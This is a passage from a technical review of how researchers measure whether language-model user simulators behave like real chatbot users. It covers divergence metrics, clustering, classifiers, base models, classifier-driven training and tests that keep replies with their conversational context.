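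The simulators also resemble one another more than they resemble people. Mehri and colleagues compared every pair of simulators on both tasks, 552 comparisons in all, and JS was below .10 in 30 per cent of them. The lowest JS between any simulator and real users was .246. UserLM-8b and GPT-5.4 mini differed most from the other simulators.

### What the joined descriptions hide

Mehri and colleagues also embedded and clustered each facet separately. These are the JS scores on coding:

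| Facet | Other real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | .039 | .126 | .163 | .229 |
| Responses | .032 | .279 | .302 | .408 |
| Context | .029 | .202 | .222 | .242 |
| Communication style | .028 | .550 | .417 | .356 |
| DAMSL dialogue acts | .026 | .425 | .429 | .431 |
| SGD dialogue acts | .321 | .676 | .627 | .505 |
| All six joined | .028 | .246 | .248 | .349 |

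Gemini makes requests much as people do, but its communication style hardly overlaps with theirs. The joined text, in the last row, has a surprisingly low score of .246, even though it contains the description of communication style, which scores .550 on its own. Real and simulated users must differ at least as much on the whole text as on style, and clustering can only hide differences, apart from noise of about .03. The true difference on the joined text is therefore at least about .550, and the 500 clusters of joined descriptions miss more than half of it.

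The classifier gives the same answer by a different route. JS between two equally large collections equals the amount of information that a text carries about which collection it came from. If a classifier guesses the collection with error rate e, then

JS ≥ ln 2 + e · ln e + (1 − e) · ln(1 − e)

An accuracy of 96.4 per cent means an error rate e of .036, so Gemini's JS must be at least .54. GPT-5.4's must be at least .48 and UserLM-8b's at least .39. All three minimums are higher than the JS values computed from the clusters. So the headline scores are useful for comparing simulators with each other, but they make all of them look closer to people than they are.

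The lost information is probably mostly about tone. In a long description covering six facets, a few words such as "thanks the assistant warmly" have little effect on how k-means divides the texts, but a classifier can learn to detect them.

To find which behaviours set simulated users apart from real ones, Mehri and colleagues grouped the 100 largest clusters for Gemini on coding by whether real users, simulated users or neither dominated, then listed the terms that distinguished each group. The balanced clusters are about rejecting a proposed solution, asking for alternatives and reporting errors. The clusters dominated by simulated users contain terms such as "thanks awesome", "consistent positivity" and "formal pleasantries".

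The clusters that Gemini missed contain "message terse" and "authoritative", but also fragments such as "did respond" and "evaluation occurred". The analysis removed common words, so these fragments probably began as "did not respond" and "no evaluation occurred". If so, the users Gemini misses include those who get an answer and leave without replying. That would fit the data on which Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b, which work out to about two user messages per WildChat conversation.

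### UserLM-8b, from first place to last

UserLM-8b is the model that Naous and colleagues trained to write the user's side of WildChat conversations. Its rank among the 24 simulators on coding depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | UserLM-8b's score | Rank of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy (lower is better) | 90.9% | 1 |
| NN | .867 | 3 (tied) |
| Forward KL | .328 | 5 |
| JS | .349 | 7 |
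| MAUVE | .093 | 7 |
| Backward KL | .388 | 11 (tied) |
| JS, raw conversations embedded | .170 | 24 |
| MAUVE, raw conversations embedded | .406 | 24 |

The classifier result comes from style. The untrained simulators are assistants acting as users, and nearly all of them are too polite and too tidy, so a classifier can identify them from a single trait. UserLM-8b learned from messages that people typed, and it had the lowest JS of all 24 on communication style (.356, with GPT-5.4 next at .417). It still rarely passed as human, since the classifier was wrong only once in eleven tries.

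UserLM-8b probably does well on NN because it varies its behaviour and NN doesn't penalise invention. But NN separates these simulators only weakly. Scores on coding range from .824 to .872, and third place is .005 behind first.

Forward KL also rewards coverage, but unlike NN it accounts for frequencies, and UserLM-8b drops to fifth on it. It drops again on backward KL because some of its output is unlike what people write. Naous and colleagues found that it sometimes repeated an earlier message or copied its goal word for word, and they filtered out such replies before using it to test an assistant. They also found that it made demands that weren't in its goal in 44 per cent of its test conversations, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that simulators trained this way sometimes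 switch roles and answer as the assistant, and they show UserLM-8b ending a conversation before it has stated all its requirements.

Repetition and role-switching are invention errors. On coding, UserLM-8b has the largest gap between forward and backward KL of any simulator (.060), with backward KL higher. JS and MAUVE combine both kinds of error, so UserLM-8b ranks in between on those metrics, at seventh.

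The last two rows come from a separate test of whether the behaviour descriptions were necessary. Mehri and colleagues repeated the analysis on embeddings of the raw conversations, and most simulators then looked almost human on coding, with a JS of around .05, barely above what chance alone produces with 5,000 texts and 500 clusters. They attribute this to surface similarity. Each simulator had received the goals of the real conversations, so the subjects matched by design, and clusters of raw conversations mostly reflect subjects.

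UserLM-8b came last because it doesn't keep to the goal. Gul and colleagues describe its conversations as natural but meandering, and a conversation that wanders off or stops early ends up in a different topic cluster from the real one. The assistant's replies make up much of the raw text, and they wander too. But those replies can't fully explain the result, because UserLM-8b also had the worst JS (.160) when Mehri and colleagues embedded only the user's messages. The only other simulators with a JS above .10 on raw conversations were the two smallest Qwen models, which probably also had trouble staying on the subject.

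The same model is the most human-like of the 24 when the embedding represents how a user talks, and the least human-like when it represents what the user talks about. The first result matters more to a developer who wants the simulator to talk realistically, and the second to one who wants it to complete a specified task.

UserLM-8b had a large advantage. Mehri and colleagues took their test conversations from a pool prepared by Naous and colleagues, and 90 per cent of that pool was UserLM-8b's training data. If they sampled without regard to that split, UserLM-8b had been trained on about nine in ten of the conversations it had to imitate. Mehri and colleagues warn readers to treat its results with caution. The warning applies even more to writing, where UserLM-8b came first on all five measures and the classifier.

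The other trained simulator, humanlm-opinion, comes from *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to make the stance and emotion behind the model's replies match those behind real people's replies to, for example, a news post. On coding it nearly ties with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, although it has only 8 billion parameters. Mehri and colleagues write that the trained simulators do especially well on communication style and dialogue acts. On coding, this is true of UserLM-8b on two of the three facets covered by that claim, but of humanlm-opinion only on SGD acts. On communication style, humanlm-opinion scored .527, behind GPT-5.4.

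### KLs that cannot belong to the same histograms

GPT-5.4's forward and backward KL on coding are .261 and .265. JS can't exceed a quarter of their sum, about .13, but the reported JS is .248. The reported JS exceeds this limit in every row of the main results, including the human baseline, so the three scores in a row can't all come from the same pair of histograms.

The JS and MAUVE scores are consistent with each other. On the context facet, for example, the human baseline has a JS of .029 and a MAUVE of .955, the same pair of values that GPT-2 XL had in the journal paper on MAUVE. So the KL scores are the inconsistent ones, likely because of smoothing. The explanation below is an inference from the published figures.

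Mehri and colleagues set the smoothing constant to 1/k, which changes very little if the program adds it to each cluster's count, as in the standard formula. But suppose the program added 1/k to each cluster's share instead. The shares then add up to 2, and rescaling them gives

smoothed share = (p + 1/k) / 2

which is the average of the real histogram and a completely flat one. Half of what the KL compares would then be identical on both sides.

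The human baseline is one of two published results that support this. With 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, chance alone should give a KL of about .10. Averaging with a flat histogram halves every difference between the two sets of shares. When the differences are small, KL depends on their squares, so it falls to a quarter, or .025, which is the reported baseline on coding. Uneven clusters would lower it a little more, and the baseline on writing is .016.

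The other is the worst simulators. Qwen3.5-2B has a MAUVE of .009, so its histogram barely overlaps with the human one. If two histograms didn't overlap at all and each filled half the clusters evenly, adding 1/k to the counts would give a KL of about 9. Adding 1/k to the shares would give ½ · ln 3, or .55, in both directions, which is close to Qwen3.5-2B's reported KLs of .584 and .591.

Mehri and colleagues can't have computed JS on the same averaged histograms, because most of their simulators have a JS above .35, which is impossible for two histograms that are each half flat.

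This kind of smoothing hides the difference between the two directions of KL, which is the main reason for reporting both. A cluster of average size that the simulator never enters has a human share of 1/k and a simulated share of zero. After smoothing, the shares are 1/k and 1/(2k), so a behaviour that the simulator never shows counts as one it shows half as often as people do. The earlier example of terse commands, detailed questions and thanks shows the effect on the narrow simulator, N, and the inventive one, X:

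| Simulator | Forward KL | Backward KL | Forward KL, averaged with flat | Backward KL, averaged with flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (omits questions) | .695 | .419 | .117 | .105 |
| X (too many thanks) | .410 | .689 | .093 | .107 |

N's forward KL was two thirds higher than its backward KL. After averaging, it is only a ninth higher, and the two simulators are almost level on backward KL. Averaging has therefore probably shrunk the gap between UserLM-8b's two KLs, which is .060, the largest on coding, from a much larger one. For the same reason, although GPT-5.4's two KLs are nearly equal, this doesn't show that it leaves out text real users write as much as it adds text they don't.

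The inference doesn't undermine the ranking by JS and MAUVE, but it means these KLs aren't comparable with KLs from other papers. The tighter bound from the earlier section (JS is at most 4/27 of the sum) implies that GPT-5.4's true KLs add up to at least 1.67, not .53.

### GPT-5.4 mini at both ends of the ranking

Forward and backward KL rank GPT-5.4 mini in opposite ways on the SGD dialogue-act facet for writing, the clearest case of two measures doing so for one simulator. Its forward KL (.626) is the lowest of the 22 untrained simulators, and the others range from .775 to .864. Its backward KL (.722) is the highest, and the others range from .593 to .647. It ranks eighth on JS (.669), and its MAUVE is .005, the same as for nearly all the others.

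The usual reading, that GPT-5.4 mini covers more of what people do than its rivals and also does more that people don't, is doubtful. A JS of .669 is close to the maximum of .693, so the simulator's histogram and the human one hardly overlap, and almost everything people do is missing from the simulator's clusters, whichever model is used. With so little overlap, KLs smoothed as described above depend mostly on how many clusters each side fills.

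Suppose people and the simulator share no clusters, and each side spreads its texts evenly over its own. If people fill a tenth of the clusters and the simulator fills the rest, forward KL is .98 and backward KL is .59. On coding, most simulators have SGD scores very close to this, around .96 and .61, so people could be the less diverse side. That is plausible on this facet, since a real conversation of one or two messages gives a very short list of labels, and thousands of people would share the same list. Mehri and colleagues instead take the higher forward KL as a sign that simulators miss the diversity of people's dialogue acts.

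If this explanation is right, GPT-5.4 mini is the exception on writing because its conversations fall into fewer clusters than the other simulators' do, which raises backward KL and lowers forward KL. This is a guess, because the published figures don't include the histograms. GPT-5.4 mini's two ranks are opposite only on writing. On coding, it again has the highest backward KL (.737), but its forward KL (.987) is also among the highest.

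### Real users who seem unlike other real users

On coding, even real users score a MAUVE of only .117 and a JS of .321 against other real users, whereas the human baseline MAUVE on the other five facets is between .924 and .961. Nearest-neighbour similarity on coding is still .993, so almost every real user has a close match in the other group.

A JS of .321 is too large to be sampling noise. With 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, chance produces at most about .03, wherever k-means draws the boundaries. Something must separate the two groups consistently, but it is unlikely to be a real difference in behaviour, because the two groups have a JS of .026 on the DAMSL facet, which describes the same messages in sentences.

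The probable cause is that this facet consists of labels. With only twelve labels and short conversations, many texts are identical or nearly so, such as "inform_intent, request" and "request, inform_intent". K-means must still produce 500 clusters, so it splits these near-duplicates along tiny differences in their embeddings. Any small but consistent difference between the two collections then determines which cluster a text falls in. One collection might have slightly longer conversations, or the embedding program might round numbers slightly differently when it processes the two collections in separate batches. NN hardly changes, because the texts are still close together.

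The markers that Kornhardt and colleagues inserted into web texts had a similar effect. Here, the effect is that even a perfect simulator would score at most .117 on coding and .108 on writing, and the 22 untrained simulators all score between .005 and .008. On writing, backward KL rates UserLM-8b as closer to real users (.430) than other real users are (.501), so it is no use for ranking simulators.

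The problem seems to be confined to this facet. The joined descriptions include the labels, but these are a small part of a longer text, and the baseline JS is the expected .028. On writing, the five published human-baseline scores for communication style are identical to those for context, which may be a copying error. These problems would have gone unnoticed without a baseline for each facet. From the simulators' scores alone, a reader would conclude that no language model can reproduce people's dialogue acts at all.

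### Testing the clusters

Mehri and colleagues tested whether the clusters group similar behaviour by showing people three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and asking which didn't belong. Fifteen computer science graduate students each judged 25 such sets. They picked the right one 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and largely agreed with each other.

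The clusters are therefore not arbitrary, at least for descriptions of this kind. But the test is easy, because with 500 clusters a randomly chosen outsider will usually come from a cluster quite unlike the one it is compared with. The test would detect clusters that mix unrelated behaviours. It doesn't show whether two neighbouring clusters differ in a way that matters, even though JS divergence treats them as just as different as distant ones.

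They also recomputed the rankings with other settings and measured the rank correlation between each pair of versions:

| What changed | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model (three models) | .80 | .97 |
| Clustering method (three methods) | .95 | .98 |
| Number of clusters (50 to 2,000, against 500) | .94 | 1.00 |

The choice of embedding model matters most, as in the damage tests. JS gave the most stable ranking in every comparison, sometimes in a tie, and backward KL usually gave the least stable. All five measures also correlated fairly well with the classifier's accuracy, with absolute correlations of at least .80.

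These correlations measure agreement on the order of the simulators, not the size of the gap. The simulators also vary widely in quality, from GPT-5.4 to a model with under a billion parameters, and the worst models come last with almost any settings. An individual simulator can still move far in the ranking, as UserLM-8b did.

Qwen3.5-122B describes the behaviour in all these tests. It is also one of the 24 simulators and the assistant in every simulated conversation. If it describes its own writing style differently from a person's, the clusters will reflect that difference. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on a capable model to write the descriptions.

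The description step changes the results most. Mehri and colleagues argue that the low divergences of raw conversations prove it necessary. Their argument holds for coding, where the JS for raw conversations ran from .039 to .170. On writing the JS was not low, at .278 to .429, and there is no raw-conversation baseline to show how real users would have scored. A stronger argument for the descriptions is that they suit the question being asked, because a developer who already gives the simulator its topic has little reason to measure whether the topics match.

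### Mixing simulators

Since simulators err in different ways, Mehri and colleagues tried using two at once, choosing at random which of them would play the user in each conversation. The JS scores for some of the pairs were:

| Pair | Coding: better one alone | Coding: mixed | Writing: better one alone | Writing: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | .246 | .226 | .466 | .459 |
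| gpt-oss-120b and gemma-4-31B | .297 | .288 | .537 | .514 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | .246 | .251 | .411 | .401 |
| gemma-4-31B and UserLM-8b | .297 | .270 | .411 | .441 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | .248 | .291 | .479 | .491 |
| gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | .297 | .346 | .545 | .572 |

Mixing simulators can help because their errors partly cancel. In the earlier example, N asks too few questions and X gives too many thanks, and their JS scores are .121 and .119. An equal mixture of the two sends 60 per cent terse commands, 15 per cent questions and 25 per cent thanks. Its JS of .078, forward KL of .323 and backward KL of .347 are all lower than those of either simulator.

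On fixed clusters, an even mixture of two simulators is guaranteed only to have a JS no worse than the average of their scores, because JS is a convex function of the model's distribution. The mixture beats the better simulator only if the two make different enough errors. Gemma and Claude Haiku behave similarly, and Haiku is much further from people, so mixing them gave a worse score than Gemma alone.

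Mehri and colleagues tested mixtures of eleven pairs of simulators. The mixture had a lower JS divergence than both of its members for six pairs on coding and seven on writing. They report that pairing UserLM-8b or GPT-5.4 mini with a stronger model improved on the individual simulators on writing, which was true for five of the eight such pairs, with gains between .003 and .021. These gains are small compared with the remaining distance. The best mixture on coding had a JS of .226, about eight times the human baseline.

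The design may limit how much any simulator can improve. Each simulator is given only the user's goal, so it has to fill in how the user behaves, and it tends to do this the same way every time. In a follow-up with the same first author, *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe how a particular user behaves. Simulators that received these descriptions alongside the goal varied more from user to user and were closer to the real population. Each description is based on a real conversation by the same person, so the method needs a sample of the users it is meant to replace.

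## Base models and trained simulators as stand-ins for human speakers

Nearly all of the 24 simulators in the study by Mehri and colleagues were assistants instructed to act like users, and most were too polite to pass as people. Other researchers have tried to remove or measure that fault. Kang and colleagues use base models, which have not been trained as assistants. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, train a simulator against a classifier built to distinguish it from real users. Liu and colleagues label what users do and compare how often real and simulated users do it. All three studies rely at least partly on scores that pool messages from every conversation, so these scores don't measure whether a message fits the conversation it came from.

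### Base models as users

A base model is a language model that has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Kang and colleagues argue that this training replaces the variety of human speakers with a single voice. They call base models "persona mixture models" because web text comes from many kinds of people, and a model that continues it has to imitate whichever kind is speaking.

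To test this, the researchers gave each model real conversations up to the point where a person replied, and had it write eight versions of each reply. They used 1,024 conversations each from Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat (another public collection of chatbot conversations). They also used smaller samples from two collections in which people played out a task, MultiWOZ (such as booking restaurants) and DialOp (planning a trip). For MAUVE, they drew one of the eight replies at random for each conversation and embedded only the replies, without the conversations before them. They used about one cluster for every ten replies and averaged the scores over repeated draws.

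| MAUVE, base model / chat version | Reddit | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | MultiWOZ | DialOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | .966 / .900 | .966 / .623 | .950 / .703 | .674 / .669 | .594 / .490 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | .967 / .773 | .969 / .501 | .950 / .604 | .713 / .750 | .564 / .396 |
| Qwen3-14B | .955 / .777 | .968 / .874 | .954 / .833 | .712 / .510 | .644 / .084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .965 / .695 | .861 / .781 | .821 / .764 | .617 / .353 | .464 / .390 |

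On the first three collections, the three larger base models score between .950 and .969. The formula for MAUVE's ceiling gives about .967 for two human samples of this size, so by this measure the models' text is about as close to the human text as a second human sample would be. But the base model Llama-3.1-8B scores only .861 on WildChat and .821 on LMSYS-Chat. On the task dialogues, no base model scores above .713, and the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B scores higher than the base version on MultiWOZ.

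The task is also easier than the one Mehri and colleagues set, because the model writes only one reply after a real conversation and its own earlier mistakes can't affect that reply. Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat were public before most of these models were trained, so the models' training data may include some of the test conversations.

On WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, the chat versions of Qwen3 have the highest MAUVE of the six chat models in the published tables but the least varied replies. The Vendi score estimates how many of a set of texts are really distinct. For eight replies on WildChat, it is 3.3 for Qwen3-14B and 5.5 for the chat version of Mistral, whose MAUVE is far lower (.623 against .874). This can happen because MAUVE uses only one reply per conversation. A model that answers a given message in much the same way every time can still produce a varied collection, because the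 messages differ.

### Sequences of dialogue acts

Kang and colleagues also computed JS on MultiWOZ, using labels for what each turn does, such as "inform", "request" or "thank". They compared how often each label, or sequence of labels over two or three turns, occurs with real and simulated users. In each sequence only one user turn comes from the model, and the rest come from the real dialogue. Their published figures are the square root of JS, so the table gives their squares to match the JS values elsewhere.

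| JS on dialogue acts | One turn | Two turns | Three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | .033 | .077 | .109 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, chat | .038 | .089 | .120 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | .031 | .074 | .106 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | .014 | .075 | .103 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | .032 | .080 | .110 |
| Qwen3-14B, chat | .034 | .125 | .151 |
| Tandem model | .008 | .048 | .078 |

The evidence for base models is weaker here than with MAUVE. Only Qwen3 shows a large gap, and the chat version of Qwen2.5 is closer to people than its base model on single turns. Labelling error probably accounts for part of every score. The labels for real users came with the corpus, but a classifier labelled the models' replies, and that classifier matched the corpus labels exactly on only 88.6 per cent of real user turns.

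The paper also measures what it calls vocabulary overlap, which compares these label sequences rather than words. It is the share of the 100 most common human sequences that are also among the model's 100 most common. For three-turn sequences, the overlap is .74 for Mistral's base model, .67 for its chat version and .84 for the tandem model. For single turns, every model scores only .07 or .08, because there are too few different labels for any model to score much higher.

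### What base models still get wrong

Base models sometimes drift off topic and lose track of what the speaker wanted. In one WildChat conversation, a user asked whether the chatbot was ChatGPT 4 and then asked what version it was. In place of that second question, Mistral's base model wrote "How can we make you the me?" To address these faults, Kang and colleagues use a tandem model, in which a base model proposes several replies and a chat model chooses one but cannot reword it.

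Base models also write less predictably than people. If a model matched people exactly, its perplexity would be about the same on its own replies as on theirs. On WildChat, Mistral's base model has a perplexity of 3.6 on the human replies and 9.0 on its own. Some of that gap may come from users pasting in text the model has seen or can easily continue, but the gap is wide for a model with a MAUVE of .966.

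Another problem, noted by Kang and colleagues, is that both base and chat models struggle to "unknow" what they have learned, so they are poor stand-ins for a pupil who is solving a problem the wrong way. Base models do reproduce typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them.

Chat models have a different fault. They tell the other speaker too much at once. In one DialOp conversation, the other speaker opened by asking how the user was. The real user and the base model both said they were fine, but the chat model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were safe during Covid. Across the model families, chat models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

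### DIAL: training against a classifier

Zhu and colleagues needed simulated users for Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI. They began with a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B, and trained it on up to 160,000 real sessions. This made it far more realistic but also repetitive. They then ran three rounds of the following loop:

1. The simulator holds conversations with chatbots.
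2. A classifier trains on real and simulated sessions. After each user message, it estimates the probability that the session is real.
3. Each simulated message gets a reward equal to the change it causes in the log-odds of "real". A message that drops the probability from .8 to .5 lowers the odds from 4 to 1, so its reward is ln 1 − ln 4, or −1.39.
4. For the two worst messages, the simulator writes eight alternatives, and the classifier scores them.
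5. The simulator trains on pairs of replies, learning to prefer the one that made the session look more real. The researchers keep only pairs in which the preferred reply has a positive reward and the other a negative one.

Each round starts with a new classifier, trained only on the latest simulator. The preference pairs stay fixed within a round, which makes it harder for the simulator to exploit a weakness in one classifier.

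To compute MAUVE, Zhu and colleagues pooled all the user messages from the simulated sessions and compared them with all the real ones, using 250 clusters. The KL divergence in the table compares how often the chatbot commits each kind of fault, such as repeating a question, with real users and with simulated ones. Zhu and colleagues don't state the direction of the divergence. The correlation measures how well the simulator predicts which of 14 chatbots commit more faults.

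| Simulator | MAUVE | Two-word variety (people: .872) | Raters who spotted the real session | KL on chatbot faults | Correlation with real fault rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on real sessions only | .944 | .728 | 67% | .671 | .528 |
| After round 1 | .963 | .839 | 64% | .630 | .685 |
| After round 2 | .984 | .821 | 56% | .318 | .818 |
| After round 3 | .974 | .841 | 55% | .148 | .781 |

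The loop improved every measure, but the best round to stop at depends on the measure. MAUVE and the correlation are better at round 2, whereas the KL on faults is much better at round 3. The classifiers also had more trouble with round 3. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is always right, their verdicts after ten user messages score 51 for round 2 and 34 for round 3. The raters' results are too close to show which round is better, because they judged only 100 pairs per simulator and the difference between 56 and 55 per cent is one pair.

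The conflict is sharper in the earlier training. With 10,000, 40,000 and 160,000 real sessions, MAUVE was .936, .919 and .944, and two-word variety was .756, .782 and .728, so ranking the three by variety reverses their ranking by MAUVE. The researchers measured variety within each session but pooled the messages for MAUVE. If one simulated user says "I don't know" eight times and seven others never say it, the pool is the same as if all eight had said it once.

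A high MAUVE score also didn't guarantee a useful simulator. Llama-3.3-70B without extra training had a MAUVE of .121, against .944 for the version trained on 160,000 sessions. Yet it did slightly better on both fault measures, with a KL of .542 and a correlation of .629. With only 14 chatbots, the difference in correlation could easily be due to chance. The untrained model also provoked far fewer faults than real users do, so it would have made every chatbot look better than it is. The faults are also uncertain, because GPT-5 identified them and a human annotator agreed with only 45 per cent of those it flagged.

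### Named behaviours and total variation distance

A KL on fault categories tells a developer more than a KL on clusters, because the categories have names. Liu and colleagues apply this idea to the users. They collected about a thousand real conversations on 16 subjects, had simulators pursue the same tasks, and compared the two sets on eight dimensions:

- what users ask for, and the feedback they give;
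- the emotions they express, the personal details they reveal, and what they seem to know;
- the length of their messages, their language, and their errors.

For intent, feedback, emotion and personal details (which the paper calls identity), they use the total variation distance, which appeared earlier as an alternative to MAUVE's area:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

This is the share of one collection that would need relabelling for its proportions to match the other's. For the earlier simulator N, the differences are .40, .40 and 0, so TV is .40. For X they are .20, .20 and .40, and TV is again .40. TV is symmetric, runs from 0 to 1 and needs no smoothing. Unlike KL, it does not depend on the ratios between proportions. If 2 per cent of real users complain and the simulator never does, forward KL is infinite but TV can be as low as .02.

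The table gives TV multiplied by 100. A simulator with a persona plays a character suited to the task, such as someone newly diagnosed with diabetes, and one without a persona plays "a human user".

| Simulator | Intent | Feedback | Emotion | Identity | Words per conversation (people: 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 | 659 |
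| GPT-5.2 with persona | 14.9 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 | 2,102 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.3 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 | 418 |

A developer can use these results to see what to fix. GPT-4o mini gives too much praise. The persona brings the emotions GPT-5.2 expresses closer to those of real users, but it also makes the simulator reveal far more about itself and write three times as much. A single score over cluster histograms would combine the gain and the loss. Real users who want help with a job application mostly ask the chatbot to write or revise something, whereas GPT-4o mini asks how to do it. Clusters could hide this difference too, since both kinds of request are about CVs and k-means may well put them together.

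However, named categories miss any fault that nobody thought to name. They also depend on the labeller, here a language model. When Liu and colleagues checked its feedback labels by hand, it did fairly well on the two common categories, "no feedback" and "explicit positive feedback". Explicit criticism, which simulators most often lack, appeared only 15 times in the check.

The tables also give no human baseline, so it is hard to tell whether UserLM-8b's 3.0 on emotion is an error or noise. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes one. In that study, 451 people played customers who wanted an AI agent to change a flight or return an order, and 31 language models played the same customers. An index of behaviours, ratings and outcomes scored similarity to people from 0 to 100. People scored 92.9 when compared with other people, and the best simulator scored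 76.0. UserLM-8b, which was closest to people on most of Liu and colleagues' measures, scored 61.7 and ranked 21st. It was trained on WildChat, which supplied part of Liu and colleagues' test, and not on customer service conversations.

### The right replies in the wrong conversations

A simulator could produce exactly the four replies that real people gave in four conversations, but put each one in the wrong conversation.

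| The chatbot has just | Person's reply | Simulator's reply |
|---|---|---|
| asked where the user is flying from | "Leeds" | "it says syntax error on line 4" |
| written some code | "it says syntax error on line 4" | "make it shorter" |
| written a poem | "make it shorter" | "yes, for 8 people" |
| asked whether to book a table | "yes, for 8 people" | "Leeds" |

Almost none of these conversations makes sense, but the two collections of replies are identical. The two histograms are therefore the same for any embedding model and any number of clusters, so both KLs, JS and TV are 0 and MAUVE is 1. Nearest-neighbour similarity is also 1 because every human reply has an exact match.

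The fault appears if we count pairs of a message and its reply. People produced four pairs and the simulator produced four different ones, so JS is .693, TV is 1, both KLs are infinite and MAUVE is at its minimum of .004. These scores overstate the difference, though, because a second group of real people would also produce different pairs, for example by flying from cities other than Leeds.

Grouping the pairs by kind solves this. Two of the chatbot's messages are questions and two are pieces of work. Two of the replies are answers and two are requests for changes.

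| Kind of pair | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Question, then answer | .50 | .25 |
| Question, then request for changes | 0 | .25 |
| Work, then request for changes | .50 | .25 |
| Work, then answer | 0 | .25 |

TV is now .50, JS is .216 and forward KL is ln 2, or .693. The grouping hides some of the damage, because "make it shorter" is a sensible kind of reply to a piece of code, even if that user wanted something else.

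A researcher can instead compare the replies within each context and then average the results. For KL, this average equals the KL over context-reply pairs when the simulator gets the same contexts as the people did. This follows from the earlier split of KL into a part between clusters and a part inside them. With contexts in place of clusters, the part between contexts is zero because both sets of replies have the same contexts. The KL over replies alone is never larger than the KL over pairs, and the shuffled example shows that it can be zero even when the within-context KL is as large as possible.

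No language model shuffles its replies as thoroughly as this, but milder versions of the problem occur in all three studies. In Kang and colleagues' table of dialogue acts, the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B has less than half its base model's JS on single turns, but the two are nearly equal on two-turn sequences (.075 against .074). The chat model produces each kind of turn about as often as people do, but not at the same points in the dialogue. In Liu and colleagues' study, UserLM-8b has the second-lowest TV on emotion of the seven simulators, but the lowest correlation with real users in how emotions vary across the 16 subjects (.47). For example, real users express sadness more often when writing songs than when choosing brand names, and UserLM-8b didn't reproduce the difference.

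DIAL's classifiers show the same pattern. The classifier for round 3 scores 5.5 out of 100 after one user message, barely better than guessing, and 34 after ten. Much of the remaining difference between the simulator and people is therefore in how messages follow one another, which MAUVE can't measure when it is computed on pooled single messages. The MAUVE scores for counsellors' replies have the same limitation, because Steigerwald and colleagues embedded each reply without the e-mail it answered.

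### Tests that keep a reply with its conversation

For models that expose their probabilities, one such test is the perplexity of each human reply given the conversation before it, which ranks models in the same order as the average forward KL within contexts. Kang and colleagues report it for six pairs of base and chat models on all five collections, and the base model scored better in all 30 comparisons. On Reddit, the perplexity was 12.9 for the base version of Qwen2.5-14B and 32.2 for the chat version (lower is better). These results support the paper's main claim better than the MAUVE scores do, because a model that ignored the conversation would do badly. But perplexity measures coverage, so it hardly penalises a model for an occasional nonsensical reply.

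Another option is to embed the message and reply together. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this for six sets of short dialogues in *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*, and compared the real and generated pairs by Fréchet distance. With RoBERTa embeddings, the rank correlation with human ratings of the systems was between .80 and 1.00 on every set. With BERT embeddings, it was as low as .40. They didn't compare this with embedding the replies alone, so the results don't show how much the pairing helped.

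MAUVE is less sensitive to the quality of generated text when that text is embedded together with a long context. *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language* (2026) computes MAUVE on the context and the generated text together. If both collections contain the same contexts, and these are much longer than the generated text, the embeddings will be similar however bad the generated text is. One remedy is to embed only the last message of the context along with the reply.

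Scoring within each context avoids this problem but needs several human replies to the same message. For such data, *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (2022) proposes forming triangles from two texts of one collection and one of the other, then ranking the three distances between them. If people and the model write alike, the distance between texts from the same collection should be the shortest, the middle or the longest equally often. Chat logs contain only one human reply to each message, so a researcher would have to recruit people to write more.

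*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses a language model as a judge. The model is given the user's history, the current exchange, the real reply and the simulated one, and it rates how closely a reply engages with the exchange. It would give a low score to "Leeds" as an answer to a question about booking a table. But because it compares one reply with another, it can't detect a simulator that gives every user the same sensible answer, so it complements a pooled score rather than replacing it.

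Researchers can test any of these scores by deliberately damaging the data. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, damaged simulated users in ten ways, for example by giving them a different goal, deleting their requirements or telling them to approve broken work. They then applied the evaluation methods of four earlier studies. Three detected five or six of the ten kinds of damage, and the one from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, which compares average behaviour across all users, detected none. Zhou and colleagues' own method detected all ten, but the same team chose both the damage and the checks. Their method scores the population as a whole and also checks each conversation against the particular user it is meant to reproduce.
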